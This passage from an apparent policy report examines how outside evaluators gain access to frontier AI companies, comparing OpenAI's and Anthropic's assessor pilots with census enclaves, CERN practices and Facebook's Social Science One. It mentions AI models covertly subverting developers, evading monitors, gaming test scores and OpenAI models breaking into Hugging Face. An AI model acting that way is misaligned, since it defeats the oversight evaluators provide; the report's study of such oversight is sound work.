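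Four weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices and the use of internal tools. METR will publish its risk assessments, though Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive material. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models had broken into.

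Anthropic says it does this because it wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything behind them. Some of the information would help malicious people, and some is commercially valuable. Evaluators can see the evidence and give the public a reasoned conclusion. Readers then have to trust the evaluators, as readers of an ATLAS paper trust the reviewers inside ATLAS. But outside physicists can eventually examine much of the ATLAS data, while nothing guarantees that Anthropic's will ever become public.

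The METR team already looks more substantial than the March pilot, with six people instead of one and no announced end date. Amodei's promise of permanent access matters because an evaluator who stays can check whether the company fixed a problem and whether the fix still works on the next model. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says access is not enough without expertise and repeatable tests.

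### OpenAI's four agreements

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that on 22 September OpenAI named four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | Task | Team and time | Access |
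|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems; some researchers |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs by studying what happens inside the model | Interpretability researchers, using Goodfire's own platform | Model internals |
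| METR | Look for misaligned behavior that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | First phase limited to one training run | Relevant checkpoints, records of the model's attempts in training and testing, monitoring records |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and gaming of the scoring | Six weeks on site from early December | A few models, at least one of them internal only; raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |

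Apollo Research has the widest task of the four. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that demanding tests do not elicit such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Apollo deliberately calls the project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations.

The third claim shows why scope matters. Suppose the evaluators read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts of internal use and find no attempt at subversion. They can then say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about one in 1,000 (three divided by the number of transcripts). If the company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day, there could still be up to about 100 attempts a day. This limit also applies only to the records they sampled from, so if OpenAI lets them sample from only one project, they learn almost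 nothing about the others.

METR's first assessment covers the largest reinforcement learning run OpenAI had carried out. OpenAI chose the run, and METR would set its own priorities within it. The access includes records of what the model did during training, which few outsiders have seen. If those records include scores as well as the model's attempts, METR could establish whether training rewarded a bad behavior. The earlier study of o3 could only suggest that it did. OpenAI and METR had also agreed in outline on a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's AI agents.

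Goodfire's role is harder to classify. Mowshowitz says it looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. He still welcomes the extra help with interpretability. Goodfire may come closer to white-box access than any previous outside evaluator. If so, OpenAI will have given the deepest access to its model to the assessor whose work most directly serves the company.

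Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, published unusually detailed terms for its pilot with OpenAI. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment, while OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it asked for, what it received, and how any refusal affected its conclusions. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

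The pilot's six weeks include Christmas and New Year, which leaves fewer than 30 working days. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027. That seems a sensible plan for a first attempt to review the quality of a company's tests, but the later assessment will matter more, and its terms were not yet settled.

### The dispute over scope

Transluce says that its access in the pilot is "not comparable" to that of an employee. The critics and at least one of the assessors therefore agree that OpenAI has not yet delivered what Altman promised, and they disagree with the company about how much this matters.

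The critics worry most about evaluators' contact with staff. NPR reports that Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale argues that employees help evaluators by telling them what they have missed. An approved list makes this harder, because the company has to guess in advance who will have something useful to say. It may also discourage employees with complaints, because they would know that the company would hear about the conversation.

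The lack of access to Slack creates a similar problem. Messages can show what formal records of a company's decisions may leave out, such as staff ignoring an alarm for two weeks or doubting a test before it appeared in a report. Evaluators who cannot read the messages have to know what to ask for. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation before OpenAI dismissed him. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" and said the company wanted to abandon it quietly. He thinks embedded auditing works only if the auditors have an employee's access rather than a contractor's assignment.

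OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that there is a procedure for getting official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, emphasised that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

Outsiders normally get far less than the records of a large training run, and a company has good reason to keep them away from messages about customers, employees' private affairs and unrelated research. But these reasons justify excluding particular channels, not withholding all of Slack. OpenAI could let assessors search the channels where staff discuss training, monitoring and incidents, with an exception for customer data like the one in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter. Charnock and colleagues include messaging channels among the ways evaluators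 could gather information.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the scope of the assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment to cover "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. OpenAI called Meinke's account a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

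If Meinke is right, Apollo could still say something useful about its first claim, on whether training encouraged subversion, but only for the part of training it examined. It could say hardly anything about internal use, which takes place outside training. The disagreement also suggests that the two sides began work without a precise enough description of what they had agreed. A list of the models, training stages, datasets and internal uses covered would have revealed the disagreement before six people moved in.

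OpenAI's pilot comes closest to meeting the Forum's second condition, since it involves four organisations with different expertise. It meets part of the third, because assessors can describe the limits on their work and Transluce can reach a board committee directly. It is furthest from meeting the fifth, because the approved list alone rules out the candid conversations the signatories wanted.

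### Members and guests

A physicist in ATLAS and an evaluator at OpenAI both work inside an organisation, see unpublished material and need approval to publish some of it. But the institutions in ATLAS also elect its leader, known as the spokesperson, and vote on the rules for data and authorship. If they think the experiment is neglecting a question, they can press for a change through bodies they sit on. Transluce has no vote at OpenAI, though it can send the company a request, appeal if the company refuses and tell the public about the refusal.

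Members of ATLAS have this influence because the experiment needs their money and labour, and some of the detector's components would be difficult to run without the people who designed them. An AI company can train and run its models without METR. If METR withdrew, Anthropic would lose credibility and perhaps some useful findings. Evaluators' influence therefore depends on how much the company cares about its reputation, unless a law makes their approval necessary.

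Outside researchers could try to gain access by becoming more useful to companies. Goodfire's position suggests that a group that helps a company debug its training will probably see more of the model than one that only criticises it. But the comparison with CERN is dangerous here, because ATLAS physicists can safely share in the experiment's success only because they are not studying the experiment itself. An evaluator who assesses a safety system they helped a company build is judging their own work. This is a reason to keep engineering help and public assessment in separate organisations, even if the engineers end up with better access.

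For the same reason, evaluators should not adopt CERN's single voice. ATLAS withholds unreviewed results so that colleagues who want the experiment to be right can catch errors, whereas an AI company reviewing a report about itself has an interest in its conclusions. CERN's use of knowledgeable reviewers who did not do the analysis is still worth copying, and evaluators could organise this among themselves. For instance, someone from METR with the necessary clearance could examine Apollo's draft before publication, and Apollo could examine METR's. If they disagreed, both could publish their views. The company would have to let each team see the evidence behind the other's report, which OpenAI's separate agreements may not allow.

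Long-term access like CERN's would also help. Apollo's pilot lasts four months, or a little over 80 working days, which is about as long as the technical project a newcomer must complete to qualify as an ATLAS author. ATLAS can ask for that much preparation because the person may then use the data for decades. An AI company could vet and train evaluators once, then let them return for each new model without negotiating access again. They would learn how the company's systems work and be harder to mislead.

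People who share an office for years may become reluctant to embarrass one another, so a company could rotate individual researchers while their organisation kept its right of access. This happens at CERN without much planning, because students graduate and postdoctoral researchers move on while their universities remain members.

A body outside the company would still need to decide what the evaluators examine. In ATLAS, researchers are represented on the governing board. A board of evaluators could fill part of that role by choosing each year's questions, subject to security objections from the company. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's arrangements include such a board, and Apollo's dispute suggests how important one is. Apollo could choose its methods, but OpenAI decided how much of the company Apollo could apply them to.

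## Letting researchers use data and models that cannot leave the host

An AI company can host only a few embedded evaluators. Many more researchers could study its models and records from outside, as long as they never held copies. Statistical agencies have faced this problem for decades, because economists want to study individual tax and census records that the agencies may not hand out. Their usual solution is a secure enclave, a controlled computing environment where researchers analyse data they cannot take out. Staff check the results before releasing them.

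In the early 2000s, staff at the UK's Office for National Statistics began to sort the decisions behind such an arrangement into five groups, which statisticians now call the Five Safes:

- People: whether the researchers have the skill and integrity to follow the rules.
- Projects: whether the study is a proper use of the data.
- Settings: whether the room and computers prevent unauthorised use or copying.
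- Data: how much the records themselves could reveal about someone.
- Outputs: whether the results could give away anything confidential.

An agency can relax one control if it tightens others. Anyone can download a public data file, so the agency has to remove nearly all the detail that could identify a person. It can leave much more detail in data held in an enclave, because it knows who the users are and checks what they take away.

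### One project at a Research Data Center

The United States has a network of enclaves called Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, mostly on university campuses and in Federal Reserve Banks. Suppose an economist wants to find out whether small manufacturers hire more people after a large competitor closes. Published tables group firms together, so she needs the Census Bureau's records of individual firms.

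The economist starts by writing a proposal. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*, she has to show that public data would not be enough and that the study will benefit the Bureau in at least one of 13 approved ways. At least two subject experts review the proposal, while other staff consider policy, the risk of disclosure and whether the data are available. The Bureau decides within 12 weeks. Georgetown University has its own centre, and its *Contact MDI* page warns that the proposal process for Census projects often takes six to nine months.

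After approving the project, the government investigates the economist. She provides fingerprints, lists her past addresses, jobs and foreign travel, attends an interview, and swears a lifelong oath of confidentiality. This takes at least three to four months. She must have lived in the US for three of the past five years, and she can't work on the project from abroad. She could easily wait 9 to 13 months between starting the proposal and entering the lab.

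In the lab she has no phone or internet access. A co-author at another centre can open the same files and send her messages within the system. Experienced researchers can do some projects remotely, but newcomers have to start in the lab. If she wants to link her own dataset about workers, the Bureau matches people by details such as name and date of birth and gives each a code. This costs at least $25,000 per dataset.

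When the economist has results, she describes the samples and variables on a form and waits about six weeks for a disclosure check. Until then she can't mention even her sample size outside the centre. Estimates from statistical models usually pass, while maps and figures for small areas need extra review. The Bureau discourages requests to release interim figures, because releasing them can limit what it releases later. If one table covered 50 firms and the next covered 49 of them, a reader could work out the missing firm's figures by subtraction. The economist can get a faster answer if she asks to release only whether each effect is positive or negative and whether it is statistically significant.

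An AI company could adopt most of this procedure, but not the rule that a project must benefit the host, because it could use that rule to refuse its critics access. The rule does little harm at a statistics office, which gains from almost any good study of its data.

### The Meta Content Library

Meta's Content Library, which replaced the older tool CrowdTangle in 2024, applies the enclave model to social media. It contains public posts from Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Researchers can search it on a web page, or write Python or R code for its API inside one of two secure enclaves. SOMAR, the social media archive at the University of Michigan, runs one enclave and Meta runs the other.

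All applications for access to Meta's API products once went through the University of Michigan, according to the Institute for Social Research's *ICPSR to facilitate researcher access to Meta's API Products*. Since 8 December 2025, researchers have applied through Meta's own portal (SOMAR, 2026). CASD, a French data centre, now reviews the applications independently. Meta's *Get access* limits applications to universities and other nonprofit research institutions. It estimates two to three weeks for CASD's review and another two to three for Meta's processing, so successful applicants can start far sooner than they could at the Census Bureau.

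The lead researcher on each team chooses which enclave to use. According to Meta's *Secure computing platforms*, Michigan has charged $371 a month for its enclave since January 2026, plus $1,000 for a new project, or about $5,450 in the first year. Meta's enclave is free, which gives researchers with small budgets a reason to work on computers owned by the company they are studying.

Neither enclave lets researchers export raw posts. Michigan's staff can approve tables and summary statistics for release. Meta's automated check initially released only code and images such as charts, though the company planned to add a fuller review in early 2026. Meta's enclave deletes researchers' saved files on the first of each month. Michigan instead requires researchers to remove deleted posts every 180 days. Projects that study systemic risks in the EU are exempt from both deletion rules.

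Bruns and Vodden, two media researchers in Australia, criticise these arrangements in *The Challenges of Working with Platform Data from Clean Room Environments*. To reach the library through Michigan, they had to connect to one virtual computer and from there to another, which was exceptionally slow from outside the US. They found Meta's enclave much easier to use, but say its monthly deletion severely obstructs long-term studies. Both enclaves require users to write code, which shuts out many people in media and communication studies. Researchers also can't use standard software for classifying posts by hand, or consult a commercial language model. They can't bring in data from another platform's enclave either, so they can compare platforms only by using final totals.

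Others complain about limits on how much they can collect. The Social Media Lab's *A First Look at Meta's New Content Library and Content Library API* reported a limit of 500,000 search results in any seven days. According to *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), researchers could download posts only from Facebook pages with at least 15,000 followers and profiles with at least 25,000, which is a serious obstacle in small countries. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) describes a Canadian project that had collected Facebook posts since early 2022. The project lost its source of posts when CrowdTangle closed, because the project's automated system could not work with an enclave.

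Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, measured what platforms' official research tools leave out. They ran one artificial account on Instagram before the 2024 US election and one on TikTok before the 2025 German election, recorded everything the platforms sent to the accounts' browsers, and looked for the same posts in the research tools. For a single Instagram post, the browser received 236 data fields, of which Meta's API offered 100 and its web page 14. Up to about half of the posts were unavailable to researchers. A researcher who used only the official tools could not have discovered these gaps. The estimate of missing posts comes from two accounts that mostly followed politics, and both companies have since changed what they provide.

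Most of these faults come from Meta's choices about coverage, tools and deletion, and a more willing host could fix them. Combining material from rival hosts would still be difficult, but that should matter less for AI, because researchers can often compare two companies' models using only their scores on the same test.

### Adding noise to published figures

A host can also publish statistics that reveal little about any one person. Differential privacy does this by adding calibrated random noise to each figure. The strength of the protection depends on a number called epsilon (ε). Suppose *D* and *D′* are two datasets that differ only in one person's data. A method *M* of producing results is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

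P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

Differential privacy adds noise to results so that no result is much more likely with any one person's data than without it. The UK Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes a pilot that set the privacy parameter, ε, to 1, which means a result can be at most about 2.7 times as likely with a person's data as without it. One person can change a simple count by at most one, so the noise added to a count at this setting needs a standard deviation of only about 1.4. The pilot also hid any result below five.

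Facebook used differential privacy for its URL Shares dataset, which it released through Social Science One in 2020 after long delays. The dataset counts how often people viewed, clicked and shared web links, by month, country, age group and sex. Suppose the random noise added to each count has a standard deviation of 10. If 12 women over 65 in Belgium shared a link in March, the published figure would usually fall between −8 and 32, which is useless. If 12,000 people shared it, the figure would usually fall between 11,980 and 12,020, an error of less than 0.2%.

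Researchers could use such data to compare the reach of popular news sites, but not to follow a rumour through its first few dozen shares or study a small group in a small country. They also couldn't trace how a story passed from one person to the next, because the data contain no records of individuals.

Researchers can still answer some questions about rare events, because independent errors partly cancel out when counts are added. If a researcher adds up 10,000 counts of about 12 each, the total is around 120,000 and its noise has a standard deviation of 1,000 (10 × √10,000), less than 1% of the total. Other analyses need a correction. If the true counts also vary with a standard deviation of 10, an ordinary regression that uses the noisy counts to predict something else will give an estimate only half the size of the real effect.

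An AI company could publish records of how people use its chatbot in this way. The noise would hardly change figures on the millions who use ChatGPT for science, but a count of teenagers in Malta who asked about self-harm in a given week would probably be too small to distinguish from it. The company would have to decide whether to protect each message or each person. At ε = 1, hiding someone who sent 300 messages would require adding noise with a standard deviation of about 420 to a count of messages. The company could avoid adding that much noise by counting each user only once.

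Differential privacy doesn't protect trade secrets, because a competitor who wants to know how many businesses use a product will be satisfied with a figure accurate to within 0.2%.

### Sending a question to the experiment

Particle physicists have a way for outsiders to test an idea against data they never see. In 2010 Kyle Cranmer and Itay Yavin proposed RECAST, a system for reusing an experiment's old analyses. A collaboration such as ATLAS normally designs a search with particular theories in mind. It counts the collisions that pass a set of selection rules and compares the count with the number expected from known physics. If it preserves the software and a record of every step, it can later run the same search for someone else's theory.

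The outsider submits the new theory, and the collaboration simulates the collisions it predicts and how the detector would record them. The collaboration then applies the old selection rules to the simulation. The real data and the estimate from known physics stay the same. Suppose ATLAS expected 100 ordinary collisions to pass and observed 105. If the theory predicts 5,000 new collisions and 4% of them would pass, ATLAS should have seen 200 extra, so the theory is wrong. If only 0.1% would pass, the theory predicts five extra, and the search can't confirm the theory or rule it out.

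In 2019, ATLAS used RECAST to test a theory about a "dark Higgs" boson by reusing an earlier search for dark matter. ATLAS members have done most of the work with RECAST, and the collaboration has no duty to accept requests. Researchers also can't use RECAST to answer questions that fall outside the original search's selection rules.

An AI company could preserve its test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks and let outside researchers submit new tasks. The company would run the tasks on an unreleased model and return the success rates. The researchers would need no account, and the company would not have to reveal weights or transcripts. It could also rerun the same tasks on every later model. But researchers would have to show the company their tasks and trust it to report the results honestly, even when a lower score would suit it better.

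### Running code beside the weights

Researchers studying a model's internals need more than a success rate. They could write their code using an open model, and the host could then review the code, run it on a temporary copy of the closed model and check the results before releasing them. This is essentially how a census enclave works, except that the researchers never enter the secure room.

The weights are easier to protect than census records because they are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills a terabyte. If the host let out one megabyte of results a day, a thief would need about 2,700 years to extract the whole file. But a few kilobytes could describe the model's architecture or an important training method, so a person still has to check what leaves.

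Researchers already inspect the activations of open models remotely. With NNsight, a free software package, a researcher writes instructions such as "record the activations at layer 40" or "replace them with these values". The package sends these to a server that holds the model, which returns only the values the researcher asked to save. Anyone can download the weights of these models, so the service hasn't had to hide them. A company that offered the same service for a closed model would have to limit which values it returned, and how many, to protect the weights. The company would also see every experiment researchers ran on the service, including those run by its critics.

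### Hiding the test from the company

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If the questions enter a company's training data, even by accident, its next model may score well because it was trained on them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models. An evaluator who uses an ordinary API sends the company every question.

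A hardware enclave could let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights, and without the company seeing the test questions. The enclave is a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. When it starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs that fingerprint using secret keys built in by the manufacturer. The company and the evaluator each check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the software they agreed to use. If it matches, the company sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test, returns the results to whoever the two sides have chosen, and shuts down.

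Each side also has to supply code, which could secretly copy the other's material and send it out. The simplest remedy is for both sides to read all the code, but it may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, provided that software confirms the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

A 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and UK AISI used the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset as public stand-ins for a private model and private data. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the two sides took 28 minutes to agree on the test and run it, including 71 seconds of computing time. The evaluator could see the model's full architecture, which a company would want to hide in a real test.

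In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such tests in which both sides had real secrets. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unused questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model with its own questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions.

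The promise to the evaluators still depended partly on trusting Google. Its software for running the model included proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google's services signed and verified the report of what the enclave was running, and outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to confirm its fingerprint. A hardware enclave should keep its contents secret unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude, but in this test Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model. Using another company's cloud and an independent verifier would make the next trial more convincing.

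An enclave also doesn't prove that the hidden model is the one the public uses. A company could submit a better-behaved version. To rule this out, the company would have to publish a fingerprint of the weights and let someone check the deployed model against it.

The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a light model from 2025, and ran on a single GPU. The largest models need many linked chips, and the timing of messages between those chips could leak information. However, encryption slows the computation by less than 5%, and Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review the main obstacles.

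| Method | What it protects | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Approved code on the host's computers | Weights and raw user data, if staff check the results | The researcher's code and questions; some details of the architecture |
| Remote inspection of activations | Weights, if the host limits what it returns | The researcher's method; the structure of the model |
| A request to run a preserved test | Weights, activations and transcripts | The researcher's tasks; the result, if the host is dishonest |
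| Differential privacy | Individual users | Commercial secrets in large totals |
| Hardware enclave | Weights from the evaluator, and questions from the company | Anything that uninspected code could leak; both sides' secrets, if the chip's keys leak |

### RUSI's framework for secure access

A host still has to decide which of these protections a given study needs. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a guide from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, rates each type of access as a high, medium or low contributor to risks such as theft of the model, removal of its safeguards and stolen passwords. Google funded the work, which included consulting 39 experts.

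Letting researchers read a model's internals carries a high risk of theft, and access to training data could help a rival reconstruct the model. Letting researchers alter the internals is rated the riskiest overall. Queries and evaluation results are rated the least risky, though queries still carry a medium risk of theft because someone could train a copy of the model on the answers.

These ratings are expert judgements, and most of the incidents behind them did not involve outside evaluators. The ratings also group temporary changes to activations with permanent changes to weights. A researcher who alters activations on a copy that the host later deletes cannot affect the model the public uses, so a host that refused such an experiment because of the high rating would be overestimating the risk.

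In February 2023, Meta distributed the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers whose applications it had approved, and the full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In Five Safes terms, Meta had checked the people but had no control over the setting where they used the model.

Hurel and colleagues recommend controls for each risk and assign them to the host, the evaluator or both. For example, the host should make accounts expire automatically and, when evaluators work with weights, use hardware enclaves or systems that block exports. Evaluators should screen their staff and store transcripts securely.

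Some of these controls conflict with double-blind testing. Hurel and colleagues want someone to log each session and review the pattern of queries, which could reveal an attempt to copy the model, but a company can't do this without seeing the questions. It could instead limit the number of questions and let only the scores leave the enclave. In the Gemini test, however, AVERI's staff needed to receive the answers because they marked them themselves. A second model inside the enclave could mark the answers, provided that both sides trusted its scores.

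## Turning an award into working access

Researchers may wait more than a year for data that turns out to be faulty, even when reviewers have chosen good projects and engineers have planned a secure way to deliver the data. This happened at Social Science One, which Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded in 2018 so that academics could study Facebook's effect on elections.

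### King and Persily's design

Companies let consultants see almost everything but control what they publish, while outside academics can publish freely but see very little. King and Persily (2019), in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, argue that no company will give the same person both full access and full freedom to publish, so they propose giving each to a different group. A commission of senior academics would sign confidentiality agreements, see whatever it needed inside Facebook and give up the right to publish research based on what it saw. Other academics would apply for particular datasets and publish without Facebook's approval.

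The commission would make the final decision on each proposal, so it could turn down a project that touched on a secret lawsuit without revealing why. It would also vouch for the data. Eight foundations with differing politics pooled their money for grants, and the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), an American nonprofit, organised peer review. Facebook helped choose the general topic and the two co-chairs but had no part in selecting projects. If Facebook broke its promises, the commission had to tell the public, and King and Persily describe no other penalty.

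The call for proposals went out in July 2018. A Harvard announcement, *Social Science One set to release massive trove of Facebook data* (2018), described the first dataset as available that day. It would contain more than half a trillion numbers about every link Facebook users had clicked in the past year, including what types of people had clicked.

### Awards without the data

Facebook was not ready to share that dataset. The tables would have divided users into so many groups that some contained only a few people, so someone malicious could in theory have worked out what one person had seen. King and Persily disclosed this problem in April 2019, nine months after the call, in *First Grants Announced for Independent Research on Social Media’s Impact on Democracy*.

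The first awards went to more than 60 researchers at 30 institutions in 11 countries. According to Facebook's announcement, *First Grants Announced for Independent Research on Social Media’s Impact on Democracy* (Schrage and Nayak, 2019), the winners could immediately use CrowdTangle and an archive of political advertisements, but would have to wait for the link data until Facebook had finished and tested a secure research tool. King and Persily encouraged the winners to train on the tool in June, but warned them of "the risks to their time".

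By August, 83 scholars had awards but only part of the data. Nelson (2019), in *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson*, quotes a letter from the foundations saying that the missing data had made some of the approved research impossible. The foundations recommended closing the project if Facebook did not deliver the data by 30 September. The SSRC promised to pay existing grants in full regardless, which at least protected researchers who had already hired people.

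BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Said It Would Give Detailed Data To Academics. They're Still Waiting* found many research teams on hold. Joshua Tucker of New York University, who led one of them, didn't think Facebook was stalling but said the uncertainty made it hard to get a team together. Social Science One and Facebook replied in a joint statement that more than 60 researchers had received datasets and some had begun to report findings.

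In September, Facebook released a reduced dataset on about 32 million links. According to Social Science One, it showed how often people had shared each link publicly or reported it as false, but not what kinds of people had seen it. It also covered only links with more than 100 public shares. The researchers had expected links shared by as few as 20 accounts, with only one public share, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Facebook Gives Researchers Too Little Data to Complete Project, Donor Says* (2019). The release therefore left out links that circulated in small groups, such as a rumour shared by 60 people in a small town.

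The foundations ended their support, and the Hewlett Foundation confirmed that the original project would close by the end of 2019. John Arnold, another funder, concluded that the data were "not adequate to answer most questions researchers had proposed". In December, Social Science One's European advisory committee and both co-chairs called the situation "untenable". They asked public authorities to help set up independent checks of platform data, because every finding depended on trusting the platform to supply complete and accurate figures.

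### The 2020 release

The fuller dataset, URL Shares, arrived in February 2020 with noise added to its counts. It covered 38 million links and described the types of people who had seen them. King and Persily wrote in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that they had expected the work to take two months, but it had taken twenty. They had spent most of that time negotiating with Facebook over privacy law, getting different parts of the company to agree, and waiting for it to build the necessary systems.

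King and Persily thought the biggest obstacle was how Facebook interpreted the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its own settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. Facebook sometimes argued that these prevented researchers from analysing individual-level data, even without names. King and Persily disagreed, but acknowledged that they would not have to pay if they were wrong. Facebook had just been fined five billion dollars after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

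Facebook gave a similar explanation in *Submitting Comments on Data Sharing for Social Science Research* (2020), complaining that some GDPR obligations made sharing harder even with safeguards in place. The company told BuzzFeed News that close to 20 employees were working on the project, that the technical challenge was greater than expected and that some of the promised data would never arrive. An anonymous source suspected that Facebook was afraid of what researchers might find. Facebook later released figures on who saw which links, which counts somewhat against this suspicion because those figures were among the most likely to embarrass the company.

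Even with the dataset ready, approved researchers still needed a long series of signatures. Social Science One's *Request for Proposals* (2021) describes a contract that Facebook would negotiate only if a clause was illegal where the researcher worked. An administrator with authority to bind the university signed first, followed by the lead researcher and two Facebook representatives. Collaborators and their universities then signed separate letters.

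Facebook processed new teams once a quarter and gave people access once a month. A team that met the February deadline could start at the end of April at the earliest, about ten weeks later. A team that missed the deadline by a day would have waited until the end of July. A university that took a month to sign could add another month to the wait.

### The missing American users

In August 2021, Facebook published a report on its most popular posts. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino, who had signed the committee's call for independent checks, compared the report with the researchers' dataset and found that the figures did not match. *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021) describes what followed.

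The dataset left out about half of Facebook's US users. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reports that the data included only people who had engaged with enough political pages for Facebook to estimate their politics. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error. It told researchers that the data from other countries did not appear to be inaccurate, and they again had to take the company's word for this.

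Researchers could not fix the error by doubling the American figures. People who ignore political pages probably also see and share different links.

Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner presented *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* (2021) two weeks before Facebook announced the error. They had found that older and more conservative Americans were more likely to see links to potential misinformation. After the announcement, they had to add a note saying that the paper covered only half of US users. The error probably affected their comparison of conservatives with liberals less than their totals and comparisons by age, because the political comparison could only include people whose politics Facebook had estimated. They also could not verify exactly how Facebook had changed the dataset over time, because they worked on Facebook's servers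 and had saved no earlier version.

Another team's main conclusion survived when its data were corrected. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis with the corrected data in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*. They had originally found that the dataset exaggerated the share of Facebook clicks that went to fake news, because it omitted links with few public shares. The correction lowered their estimate of that share from 10% to 7%. The share was 2.5% in a separate sample of web users collected by the research company Nielsen, so the exaggeration was about threefold instead of fourfold.

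Allen and colleagues' first paper had contained a clue to the error. When they limited the Nielsen sample to the links in Facebook's dataset, they got 7%, not 10%. They could not fully explain the gap at the time, and it disappeared when Facebook restored the missing users. The error had also made Facebook look worse than it was, which is some evidence against one researcher's suspicion that the company was deliberately undermining the work.

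Others reported losing months of work, and some feared that doctoral degrees were at risk. Facebook said the correction would take weeks. Cody Buntain, a researcher at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, said the group "should have demanded more effort to show validity in the data".

Correcting the data did not solve every problem. *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold* examines monthly figures from 46 countries between 2017 and 2021 and finds nearly identical trends in very different places. The paper attributes these trends to changes in how Facebook ranked posts, which altered the chance that a link would reach 100 public shares and enter the dataset. A researcher could easily mistake the resulting trends for changes in what people wanted to share.

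### Why good selection was not enough

None of these problems came from choosing the wrong projects. Social Science One invited proposals for an unfinished dataset, and a small trial version would probably have revealed the groups with too few people. King later told Times Higher Education that Facebook had unintentionally over-promised. OpenAI took a similar risk when Altman pledged "employee-like access" before the company had announced agreements with any assessors.

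Once Facebook was late with the data, the commission could embarrass it but could not force it to deliver. Public criticism was also risky, because Social Science One depended on the company for all its data. The co-chairs had reported delays openly, but the December statement, 17 months after the call for proposals, was the first time they joined such a blunt call for action. The foundations had little more power, because their money went to the researchers, and withdrawing it hurt the researchers more than Facebook.

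Public pressure may still have helped. Facebook released the reduced dataset in the month of the funders' deadline, and the fuller one two months after the December statement. But its staff were already working on both, so the timing doesn't show whether pressure made a difference. Persily resigned as co-chair in 2020 and continued to promote government regulation of data access, while King negotiated more specific agreements with Facebook, according to Social Science One.

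The commission was also supposed to vouch for the data, but the omission went unnoticed for about 18 months after the fuller release. Giglietto found it only because Facebook happened to publish something he could compare with the dataset. The noise added to the data could have hidden a small mistake, but not the omission of half the country's users.

### Awards of AI access

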